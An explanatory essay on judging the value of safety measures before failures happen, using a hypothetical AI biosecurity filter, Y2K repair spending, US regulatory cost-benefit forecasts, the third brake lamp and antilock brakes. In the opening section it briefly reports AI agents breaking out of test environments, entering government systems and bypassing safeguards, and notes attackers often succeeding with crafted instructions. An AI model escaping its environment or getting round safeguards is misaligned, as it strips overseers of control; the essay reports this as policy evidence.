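# Judging the value of AI safety measures before failures occur

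## What makes a safety measure valuable, and why this is hard to know in advance

A safety measure is a device, rule, test or practice meant to make a harmful failure less likely or less severe. Seat belts and railway signals are examples, as are the filters and monitoring systems, called safeguards, that companies put on artificial intelligence (AI) models. With a new technology, people usually have to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost before the failure it addresses has ever happened.

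Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the evidence dilemma in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that achieve nothing or do damage, but if it waits for conclusive data, serious harm may come first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, likewise warned in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* that people who wait for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to use it has passed.

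The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. In November 2026 the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could already point to real incidents in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Those incidents provide evidence about the control of AI agents, but very little about whether a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers have had to act on that risk with much less evidence. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out such help. But failing to rule out a risk does not establish how probable it is, and without some estimate of that probability nobody can work out what the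 protections are worth.

### A formula, and a filter

A simple definition of a measure's yearly value is

V = p × H × e − C

Here p is the annual probability that the harm happens without the measure, and H is the size of the harm in money. The effectiveness, e, is the share of that harm the measure prevents in actual use, and C is the measure's annual cost.

Suppose a company has an AI model that can answer advanced biology questions, and it is considering a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Without the filter, there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that the model made possible, which would do $100 billion of damage. The filter would prevent 60% of the expected harm and cost $50 million a year. Its expected benefit would be 0.001 × $100 billion × 0.6, or $60 million a year, which is $10 million more than it costs.

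Now halve the probability to 0.05%. The benefit drops to $30 million, the cost is still $50 million, and the filter loses $20 million a year. A change of one-twentieth of a percentage point in p has reversed the decision, and p is the number about which the company knows least. (Break-even analysis works backwards from here, to the value of p at which a measure just repays its cost.)

An effectiveness (e) of 0.6 is lower than the filter would score in a laboratory test, because it already allows for users who switch to an unfiltered model. For instance, the filter might block 90% of dangerous requests, and a third of the people it blocks might switch, which leaves 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6. Switching is a realistic worry because open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to Bengio and colleagues. As that gap narrows, e falls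 even if the filter stays the same. Attackers also get better at evasion. On the related problem of hidden or crafted instructions that make a model misbehave, developers reported that attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

C includes spending on computing and staff, but also losses that appear in no budget, such as when a filter turns away a vaccine researcher. The formula also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to losing $100 million for certain. Many people would pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss, so they would want a larger H or a different rule.

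### Is the hazard real, does the measure work, and would protection have come anyway?

Arguments about safety measures routinely treat three separate questions as one. Whether the hazard is real depends on p and H. Whether the measure works depends on e. Whether the protection would have come anyway depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the measure.

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a good case for distinguishing them. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer could read 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent heavily on repairs in the late 1990s. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that repairs in the United States cost about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

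The Y2K hazard was real, at least in places. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes failures found before the date change. Thomas had led Y2K consulting work for Deloitte & Touche and so was not neutral, but the cases are concrete enough. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system then let nobody in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about a tenth used dates, and that 4% of those had date faults. A sceptic could fairly call three or four faulty controllers out of 832 a low rate, but Kraft classed every controller as critical because a faulty one could mean undercooked food.

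Correcting a date fault removes it, so the repairs themselves were effective. The spending as a whole was less effective. Thomas recalls suppliers who forced needless upgrades on their customers, in some cases by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, and e was zero for the money spent on those upgrades.

The strongest criticism of the Y2K effort compares it with ordinary maintenance. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most organisations could have followed a policy of "fix on failure", mending faults as they appeared, and kept advance repairs for the few systems that must run without a break, such as aircraft navigation. It cites the American government's own final report, which said that surveys before the date change had found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches. Staff had fixed them, and the public had noticed almost none. One can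 therefore accept that the bug was real and that the repairs worked, and still hold that much of the money bought protection that ordinary maintenance would have supplied.

In the filter example, the baseline can matter in two ways. Suppose that firms selling laboratory materials are about to start their own checks, which will stop half of the attacks the filter would have stopped. The filter's benefit then falls from $60 million to $30 million while its cost stays at $50 million, so it is no longer worth installing. Suppose instead that the developer was already going to install the filter voluntarily. The filter is still worth its cost, but a law requiring it adds no benefit, and no cost apart from paperwork, because the $60 million benefit and the $50 million cost would have come anyway.

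There is also the matter of which world to compare with. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a model argument for why a system's protections are adequate, uses three estimates:

- the risk if the AI assistant is not available at all, based on how much time an attack would take and how much time novices are willing to spend;
- the risk with an unprotected assistant, which may shorten the work;
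- the risk with the safeguards on, using test results for how long people need to get around them.

The value of the safeguards is how much they reduce the risk from the assistant, compared with leaving it unprotected. Judging whether releasing the model makes the world more dangerous requires a different comparison, between the protected assistant and no assistant. Safeguards can remove most of the added risk and still leave enough to make release a bad idea. In the filter example, p covers only attacks that the model makes possible, so it excludes any attack that a determined group would have managed from textbooks.

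### Value at the time and value in hindsight

Suppose the company installs the filter, and p really is 0.1%. If e is the chance that the filter stops an attack when one occurs, the chance that it stops one in a given year is p × e, or 0.06%, which is about once in 1,700 years. In every other year the company spends $50 million and prevents no loss. The filter's expected value, given what the company knew, was $10 million a year, but in any given year its actual value will almost certainly be minus $50 million.

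A bad decision can also look good because of luck. When p is 0.05%, the filter is a poor purchase, but if an attack does come and the filter stops it, whoever approved the budget will seem to have made the right choice.

*Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) made this argument for the Y2K repairs two months after the date change. It compared the spending to fire insurance and described companies that had skipped the work and come through unharmed as lucky. The analogy is right in that insuring a house isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. But it doesn't show whether the premium was reasonable, and the critics objected to the price.

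The Senate committee defended the spending based on what it knew at the time. Testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the consequences of doing less were too dire. Forecasters then expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and factory equipment, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had brought the forecast down to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. A chip replacement programme that was sensible in 1998 could therefore have been wasteful by November 1999, even though the chips were the same.

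Quiggin also argues from what people could have known at the time, and had made the sceptical case in print in September 1999. On this account, the evidence was sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. The consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, so 2000 should have brought roughly twice as many. Since no failures of critical systems were reported in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That last step is too quick, because a year without failures is also what one would expect if the risk were small but very expensive. Judging the spending fairly means assessing each stage of it on the evidence available at that stage.

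### Why a prevented failure leaves little trace

Experience mostly does not settle such disputes when the harm is rare. If p is 0.1%, the chance of ten years without an attack is 99.0% without the filter and 99.6% with it. If p is actually 0.05% and there is no filter, the chance is 99.5%. Both the filter's defenders and its critics should have predicted a decade without an attack, so seeing one gives almost no evidence for either side.

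We can see that a safety measure prevented a failure when a similar system without it fails. Thomas relays one such case. At the end of 1996, a leap year, the control software at an aluminium plant could not handle day 366 and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time, switched to manual control, and saved millions of dollars. The saving is credible because it can be compared with the damage at the first plant.

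For Y2K as a whole, the closest thing to a control case was a country that had done little to prepare, such as Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and it had few problems. Quiggin takes this as strong evidence that the English-speaking countries overspent. The Senate committee explained the calm abroad differently. It said that late starters copied the methods of the countries ahead of them, many organisations simply set their clocks back, and outsiders underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Quiggin replies that copying should not have helped much if the danger really lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, and that if copying did work, Australia could have done it too. The comparison supports Quiggin's claim about overspending, but it is weaker evidence about how serious the hazard was, because Italy did some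 preparation too.

The record of what did go wrong is poor as well. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed, and the Senate committee concluded that the full extent of the problems would probably never be known. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2017) recounts that specialists who met afterwards were surprised by the calm. They credited some of it to preparation, such as the switch to manual operation, but some of their explanations implied that the danger had been smaller than they feared. Quiggin found no serious later evaluation of the costs and benefits anywhere, and Australia's official account of a programme estimated to have cost A$12 billion was 17 pages long.

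When results are this hard to interpret, people respond to the praise and blame they expect. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a formal model to show that even fully rational voters may keep re-electing incumbents who they know spend too little on prevention, if they cannot observe politicians' motives.

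Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that the public does not care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities preferred prevention to relief, even when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as others. They suggest that voters may fail to reward prevention because they seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news. Voters can therefore favor prevention when asked about it and still not reward it in elections.

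The incentives around Y2K encouraged overspending. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued for "fix on failure" stood to gain little if it went well and risked blame, or a lawsuit, if anything broke. Managers who ordered comprehensive repairs were safe, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Successful disaster preparedness also leaves no visible evidence that it worked, yet it gets too little money if Healy and Malhotra are right. The difference may be how easily people can assign blame for a failure. Everyone knew the date on which the computers might fail, so a company that had done nothing would have had no excuse, whereas an official whose flood defences fail can at least blame the rain.

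## How regulators calculate benefits in advance, and how accurate they have been

Since 1981, a series of presidential orders has required American agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of the rules they propose. Agencies therefore forecast a rule's effects before adopting it. Once the rule has been in force for some years, evaluators can measure its effects and compare them with the forecast to judge how far to trust such forecasts. Road vehicles suit this method because crashes are common and the government counts them.

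### From past deaths to dollars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles in the United States. Aiken and Brumbaugh (2023), in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, set out the formula it uses to value a proposed standard:

Benefits = target population × effectiveness × willingness to pay

The target population is the number of people killed or injured in crashes that the technology might have prevented or made less severe. It replaces p and H in the earlier formula. The company with the AI filter had to guess how likely an attack was, whereas NHTSA can count deaths that happen every year. It gets the number of deaths from a national census of fatal crashes and estimates injuries from a sample of police reports. Deciding which of those crashes the technology could have affected still takes engineering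 judgement.

Effectiveness means the same here as it did for the filter, and it is usually the hardest number to estimate. Analysts may run computer simulations, ask a panel of experts to review crash records, or run crash tests with dummies and extrapolate the results to real roads. If some manufacturers already fit the technology, analysts can compare real crashes of vehicles with and without it.

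Early fitting also lowers the death count, so the analysts have to correct for it. Suppose 940 people a year die in the relevant crashes, 30% of vehicles already have a safety device, and the device prevents 20% of deaths. If no vehicles had the device, annual deaths would be 940 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.2), or 1,000, and if all of them had it, deaths would fall to 800. A rule requiring the device would therefore save 140 lives a year, not 200, because voluntary fitting already saves the other 60.

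To compare lives with costs, analysts use the value of a statistical life. This is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, added up until the reductions amount to one expected death, rather than the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such amounts from everyday decisions in which people take safety into account, and the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives job choices and consumer purchases as examples. The department, which includes NHTSA, uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen.

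At $14.2 million each, the 140 lives are worth about $2 billion a year. Each injury counts as a fraction of the value of a life, depending on its severity. The full benefit takes years to arrive because drivers replace their vehicles slowly. Analysts discount these later benefits, counting them for less than immediate ones.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Outside road vehicles, effectiveness is often much harder to measure. One of the better cases that Aiken and Brumbaugh describe is a 2011 rule on the working hours of passenger train crews. The Federal Railroad Administration used a study of 2,800 crew members involved in 1,400 accidents, which compared accident rates at different levels of likely fatigue, to estimate that the rule would cut the risk of accidents due to human error by 67%. But the agency's baseline also had to account for a separate rule on equipment that stops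 trains automatically, which it expected to prevent 80% of the accidents such equipment can prevent. It therefore credited the fatigue rule with 67% of the remaining 20%, or about 13%.

No comparable study existed for safety management systems, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required of scheduled airlines in 2015. A safety management system is a company's documented procedures for finding and dealing with hazards before they cause an accident. The FAA's accident investigation office read the official reports on 123 past accidents involving human error and assigned each a probability that a safety management system would have averted it. The probability was 20% for most of the accidents. The agency then multiplied each probability by the deaths, injuries and aircraft damage in the accident.

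Experts gave the same round figure to most of 123 different accidents, so the 20% probably reflects a general belief that these systems help somewhat, more than a finding about each crash. If the true figure were 10%, the benefits would be half as large, and nobody could detect the mistake from the accident reports. The effect of a safety management system also depends on which hazards the company finds and what it then does about them, so nobody can work out the full cost beforehand. When the Federal Transit Administration required similar systems of public transport agencies in 2018, it could not assign any probability and described the benefits in words.

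Expert judgements matter even more when a few large accidents dominate the record. The FAA estimated the benefits of an earlier rule on pilots' rest from six crashes that had killed 112 people over ten years. One of them, in 2009, killed 50. Experts judged that the rule would have had a 50% chance of preventing it, so that crash accounted for 25 of the roughly 52 lives the rule was expected to save. If they had said 25%, the total would have fallen by almost a quarter.

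The FAA also has to avoid counting the same deaths twice. It used the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo to justify four separate rules, which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05 of averting the crash. It makes sure that such probabilities never add up to more than one, and these add up to 0.95. Adding them is correct if each number is the probability a rule adds once the others are in place. If each were instead the independent probability that the rule alone would have averted the crash, the four together would have averted it with a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 70%.

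All of these estimates start from accidents that have already happened. Aiken and Brumbaugh call the approach forensic, since it estimates how a rule would have changed the past. Past accidents provide a useful check, because an estimate that a rule will prevent more accidents than have ever occurred is probably wrong. But the method works poorly for risks that have not yet caused accidents. If nobody has died, the target population is zero and so is the calculated benefit, however dangerous the technology may be. The advance estimates for rules that enabled small commercial drones and high-speed trains counted the business opportunities but did not formally account for safety.

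Regulators of cancer-causing chemicals seldom know who fell ill because of a chemical, so they estimate how much of it people are exposed to and multiply by the extra cancer risk per unit of exposure, which may come from animal studies. Aiken and Brumbaugh think this kind of inference could give some structure to safety estimates when past data are sparse. They accept that the results would be partly speculative, but suggest that policymakers may prefer some inaccuracy to waiting while deaths accumulate.

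### Forty-seven forecasts and their results

In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews rules proposed by agencies, compared forecasts with results for 47 federal rules. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate came within 25% of it.

| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | No later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
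| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts are weak evidence of forecasting skill because they concern bans on pesticides. The forecast benefit was the amount of pesticide that would go out of use, so the forecast was correct by definition if the ban stayed in force. Of the other 27 benefit forecasts, 6 were accurate and 19 were too high. The bottom row has no gaps because the office assumed that a forecast had been right when a later estimate was missing. Among the 32 rules with later estimates of both benefits and costs, 8 ratios were accurate, 15 were too high and 9 were too low.

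Individual rules show how large the errors could be in either direction:

| Rule | Actual benefits | Actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective tape on heavy trucks (1992) | 2 to 3 times the forecast | About as forecast |
| Side-impact protection for light trucks (1991) | Twice the forecast | About as forecast |
| Rear-seat lap and shoulder belts (1989) | About as forecast | About half the forecast |
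| Head restraints in light trucks (1989) | About half the forecast | About two-thirds of the forecast |
| Work in confined spaces (1993) | Half the forecast | No later estimate |
| Chemical process safety (1991) | A tenth of the forecast | No later estimate |

The later evaluations found no benefit from three more workplace rules, on logging, scaffolding and electric power generation. The office judged NHTSA's record the best of any agency, and NHTSA was the only one that ever underestimated benefits. But only one of its eight benefit forecasts, for rear seat belts, was within 25%. It overestimated five, including those for airbags and a third brake lamp.

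To explain why benefits are so often overestimated, the Office of Management and Budget points to a prediction from political economy that organisations tend to produce information favourable to their own actions. That may be right, but honest analysts would also overestimate benefits to some extent. Suppose an agency estimates the benefits of many possible rules, with random errors, and adopts those that look best. It will tend to adopt rules whose benefits it overestimated, so their average benefit will be lower than predicted.

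Forecast costs can also be too high, because companies find cheaper ways to comply than the regulator expected. Weak enforcement lowers both the costs and the benefits. Sometimes the errors in costs and benefits cancel in the ratio but still make the net gain wrong. NHTSA overestimated both the benefits and the costs of a 1982 change to its bumper standard by a factor of about two, so the ratio of benefits to costs stayed the same, but the estimated net gain per car fell from $15 to $8.

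### How much the sample can bear

The Office of Management and Budget included every rule it could find for which a federal agency had published a forecast and an agency or academic had later published an evaluation. The resulting 47 rules are not a random sample. They date from 1975 to 1996, come from five agencies, and make up less than a tenth of the major rules of the period. The office warned that it did not know why researchers had chosen to evaluate these rules. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) add in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* that 13 of the 18 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came from a single unpublished study, and that only 5 of the 18 were economically significant.

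The choice of rules can change the conclusion. In 2000 a team at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, examined 28 rules and found that agencies overestimated the cost per unit of benefit about as often as they underestimated it. The Office of Management and Budget used 15 of those 28. It left out nine because no federal agency had made the forecast, and seven of those nine had turned out to be better value than expected. The finding that agencies tend to be optimistic is therefore fairly fragile, but there is firmer evidence that their forecasts are often wrong by a wide margin. With all the pesticide rules removed, only 9 of the remaining 34 ratios were accurate, about the same share as before.

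More recent work has found errors of similar size. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports nine new case studies with 34 comparisons between forecasts and results. By roughly the same 25% standard, 10 of 22 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness were too high, 6 were too low and 6 were accurate. Of 12 cost forecasts, 10 were too high, 2 were too low and none was accurate. The project first tried to study whole classes of rules to avoid biased selection, but the data were not good enough, so it chose most of the cases through competitions between research proposals.

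In one of those cases, the accuracy of the EPA's predictions for a single rule varied by pollutant. After the agency regulated pollution from paper mills, chloroform emissions fell almost exactly as much as it had predicted. Benzene and other volatile compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and airborne particles did not fall significantly, although the agency had predicted a decrease. In another case, the evaluation of a rule to keep *Salmonella* out of eggs compared illness from the strain found in eggs with illness from strains common in poultry but not in eggs. It could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

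Several of the overestimates that Morgenstern describes came from an outdated baseline. Agencies did not know how much companies had already done, sometimes under state rules or voluntary programmes, so they counted costs and benefits that no longer depended on the new rule. Later evaluations usually have better data, but they also need a baseline, so a gap between forecast and evaluation is not always the forecaster's mistake.

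Fraas and colleagues used 28 published studies of 13 significant EPA rules to examine why cost forecasts go wrong. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. The analysts had estimated the cost of methods that companies did not use, so better arithmetic would not have fixed the forecasts. The evidence is still patchy, and few of the 28 studies could determine a rule's total cost. Resources for the Future's *Retrospective Analysis of Environmental Regulations*, which summarises seven further evaluations, says that measurements of actual outcomes remain rare. It also reports that advance estimates left out some kinds of benefit, which makes a rule look worse than it is.

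### Why the whole can pay when single forecasts are poor

Despite these bad forecasts, total benefits have far exceeded total costs. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) calculates that the technologies covered by NHTSA's standards for cars and light trucks produced $17.3 trillion in benefits from 1968 to 2019, in 2019 dollars. The equipment and the extra fuel needed to carry it cost about $1 trillion. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths over the period, including about 40,000 in 2019.

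These totals come from later evaluations, so they do not show that the original forecasts were accurate. Kahane, who also worked on the 52-year total, explains that NHTSA first compares crashes of vehicles built just before and just after a model received a technology. Where possible, it repeats the analysis years later, and the effectiveness of seat belts, frontal airbags and electronic stability control has stayed quite stable.

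Most of the $17.3 trillion total is the value people place on staying alive and healthy. Counting only economic losses, such as medical care, lost work and damaged vehicles, Simons and colleagues put the benefits at $3.7 trillion, still about three and a half times the cost. They attribute 37% of the $17.3 trillion to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so NHTSA's public statement, which credits its standards with saving all 860,000 lives, overstates their effect. The equipment added because of the standards produced $10.9 trillion in benefits and cost $0.6 trillion. The cost figures leave out the media campaigns that persuaded people to wear seat belts.

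The measures could save 860,000 lives even though forecasts were so often wrong, partly because a few of them produced most of the benefit. Seat belts alone account for more than half of the total. They saved 457,578 lives between 1968 and 2019, according to a NHTSA estimate that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cites in *Seat belts*.

A hypothetical agency adopts ten rules, each costing $10 million and forecast to bring $50 million in benefits. Seven bring only $5 million each, two bring the expected $50 million each, and one brings $400 million. Only two of the ten forecasts were accurate, but the ten rules together cost $100 million and brought $535 million in benefits. The agency would have done better without the seven failures, which together cost $70 million and returned $35 million, so a good total does not justify any particular rule. But if the agency could not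 identify those seven beforehand, adopting all ten rules was much better than adopting none.

A forecast can be badly wrong and still support the right decision if the benefits are many times the cost. According to the Office of Management and Budget, airbags remained a reasonably good investment even though the forecast had overstated how many lives they would save by a factor of three or more. In many decisions, only a few options are both lawful and practical, and a more precise estimate would not change which of them is best.

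A measure whose expected benefit only slightly exceeds its cost has no such protection. The AI filter in the earlier example had an expected benefit of $60 million a year and a cost of $50 million. If the true benefit were 25% lower, at $45 million, the filter's cost would exceed its benefit by $5 million a year, even though the Office of Management and Budget would have classed the forecast as accurate.

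## Measures that passed their tests and did less, or did harm, in use

NHTSA overestimated the benefits of some measures, including the third brake lamp, the red light high in the middle of a car's rear. The agency had better evidence for the lamp than regulators usually have. Three controlled trials on public roads had each found that it prevented about a third of rear impacts, but it prevented only about 4% once it was standard equipment.

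### The third brake lamp

The lamp is meant to let following drivers notice sooner that the car ahead is braking. It sits close to where they usually look, and they are unlikely to mistake it for a turn signal. In experiments it shortened reaction times by about 0.11 seconds, during which a car at 60 miles an hour travels three metres.

Researchers then tested the lamp on working fleets. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier, 1981) reports a trial of 5,400 telephone company cars, half of them with the lamp, over a year and 55 million miles. The cars with the lamp had 53% fewer rear impacts in which the driver in front was already braking. About two-thirds of rear impacts are of that kind and the lamp cannot affect the rest, so the reduction in all rear impacts was about 35%. Trials with taxis in Washington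 and New York gave 36% and 34%. NHTSA rounded the results down to 33% for its 1983 forecast and required the lamp on new cars from September 1985.

In *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, Kahane and Hertz (1998) used police reports from eight states to track the lamp through its first ten years. Two earlier NHTSA evaluations had covered shorter periods.

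| Evidence | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|
| Fleet trials | 34–36% |
| Forecast, 1983 | 33% |
| First evaluation, summer 1986 | 15% |
| Second evaluation, 1987 | 11.3% |
| Ten-year evaluation: 1986 | 5.1% |
| Ten-year evaluation: 1987 | 8.5% |
| Ten-year evaluation: 1988 | 7.2% |
| Ten-year evaluation: 1989–95 | 4.3% |

Some of the apparent decline came from the evaluations themselves. Police files do not record whether a car has the lamp, so analysts compare model years. In Florida in 1987, cars from the 1986 model year, which had the lamp, were in 7,161 rear impacts and 25,989 other crashes. Cars from 1985, which mostly lacked it, were in 6,773 rear impacts and 22,959 other crashes. At the 1985 ratio, the 1986 cars would have had about 7,667 rear impacts, so they had 7% fewer than expected. But comparing the 1986 cars with 1980 cars makes the lamp seem to increase rear impacts by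 20%. This is because rear impacts make up a smaller share of a car's crashes as it ages, probably because old cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers, who more often hit something in front of them.

Analysts therefore have to correct for age. Age has little effect in the first three years of a car's life, but the second evaluation assumed that its effect was the same every year. A better correction would have lowered its estimate from 11.3% to about 8.5%. The first evaluation's estimate of 15% came from only 1,571 rear impacts, so the true figure could easily have been 7%.

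The usual explanation for the rest of the decline is that drivers grew used to the lamp. Its effectiveness halved between 1987 and 1989 and then levelled off, which is consistent with a novelty wearing off. In 1987 the lamp worked best in collisions of three or more vehicles, perhaps because drivers could see it through the windows of the car ahead. In 1989–95 it worked best in two-vehicle collisions. Kahane and Hertz suggest that people find it easier to ignore a lamp two cars ahead than one directly in front of them, although taller vehicles and tinted glass may also have blocked the view. When light trucks received the lamp in the early 1990s, drivers already knew it from cars, and it reduced rear impacts by about 5%, with no sign of a larger effect at first.

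However, novelty does not easily explain the fall from 35%. The lamp was newest in general traffic in 1986, yet it prevented only 5.1% of rear impacts that year, a smaller share than in 1987. Suppliers had produced about four million kits for adding it to older cars, so drivers may already have been used to it, but most cars on the road did not have one.

Another possible explanation is the way crashes were counted. Trial drivers reported their own, whereas the evaluations relied on police reports, which omit many minor collisions. Kahane and Hertz doubt that this explains much, because the lamp was about equally effective in crashes with and without injuries. Their finding addresses the missing minor collisions, but the trial drivers' reports could still have been biased, since the drivers could see which cars had the lamp. Differences in where the fleets drove also explain little, because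 the lamp's long-term effect was only 6% even away from traffic signals, where it was greatest. Most of the gap between the trials and ordinary use remains unexplained.

The lamp was still worth its cost. Equipping a year's new cars and light trucks cost $206 million in 1994 dollars, and once every vehicle had a lamp, they would prevent $655 million of damage a year. The savings on damage alone would cover the cost as long as effectiveness was at least about 1.4%. The lamps would also prevent 58,000 to 70,000 injuries a year, but they had no detectable effect on deaths. In about half of fatal rear impacts, the striking vehicle was travelling at 55 miles an hour or more, and at that speed a slightly earlier warning may not have saved anyone.

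The 1983 forecast of the damage avoided, $434 million, was close to the later total. It equals about $670 million in 1994 prices if the analysts used 1982 dollars, as they did for costs. They had overestimated effectiveness nearly eightfold, but they had also made cautious assumptions about repair costs and the number of crashes, and had assumed no benefit on rural roads. The close match is partly luck, because the later total includes light trucks, which the forecast left out.

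### Antilock brakes

When a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, the wheels can lock. If the front wheels lock, the car will not steer, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Antilock brakes detect that a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply its brake many times a second.

Antilock brakes (ABS) did well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests that the US road safety agency NHTSA ran between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS on. With ABS off, vehicles did so in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant. ABS shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt and concrete and by 5% on dry concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels pile up stones that help stop the car.

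Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, cites a German analysis of past crashes which predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10–15% if every car had antilock brakes. But in an early trial in real traffic, Munich taxi drivers randomly assigned to cars with the brakes crashed as often as those assigned to cars without them. The kinds of crash differed, and those that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall.

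American crash records from the early 1990s were more worrying. Cars with antilock brakes had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, and fewer with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. In 1996 NHTSA indefinitely postponed any requirement to fit them. Kahane and Dang later analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007:

| Type of crash | Cars with antilock brakes | Light trucks and vans with antilock brakes |
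|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | 1% fewer | 1% more |
| Fatal, ran off the road | 9% more | 6% more |
| Fatal, hit a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | 14% fewer |
| All crashes, fatal or not | 6% fewer | 8% fewer |

The brakes had no detectable net effect on fatal crashes, but the reduction in all crashes was statistically significant. They helped most on wet, snowy or icy roads, where they reduced at-fault collisions with other vehicles by more than a third.

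Nobody has fully explained the crashes in which cars left the road. Drivers might have lifted their foot when the pedal began to vibrate, or pumped it as they had learned to do with older brakes. They might have swerved in panic, which has little effect when the front wheels are locked but can take a car off the road when antilock brakes let those wheels keep steering. Or the system might have had a hidden defect. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) summarise several years of work on these ideas in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. A telephone survey found that many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did, or even whether their own car had them. In simulators and on test tracks, drivers sometimes steered too hard in an emergency, but they seldom left the road as a result. Tests of the equipment found no systematic fault.

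The best-supported explanation for the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with antilock brakes is that drivers didn't know how to use them. From 1995, public campaigns told drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the increase dropped from 28% to 9%. Harless and Hoffer, whose work Kahane and Dang review, found that the early increase was almost confined to drivers who had been drinking. But on wet, snowy or icy roads the increase for cars was still 34%, and Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation. They suggest that hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a skid.

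The track tests could not have shown this. The drivers were experts who knew to brake firmly and steer gently, and no test began with the vehicle already sliding. TRL, a British transport research organisation, also concluded from a survey of drivers that antilock brakes had not reduced accidents as much as they could.

The brakes may still have been worth buying. Kahane and Dang estimate that fitting them to a year's new vehicles would save $6.0–7.6 billion over the vehicles' lives, excluding any benefit from preventing deaths or serious injuries. Americans were then buying roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so fitting them all at $382 each would cost about $6.1 billion.

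### Did drivers trade the extra safety for speed?

A more general explanation for disappointing results is that people may drive less carefully when a device makes driving safer. Economists call this the offset hypothesis, and psychologists call it risk compensation. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a claim from around the late 1930s that drivers with better brakes soon learn how much sooner they can stop and leave themselves only the same relative margin as before.

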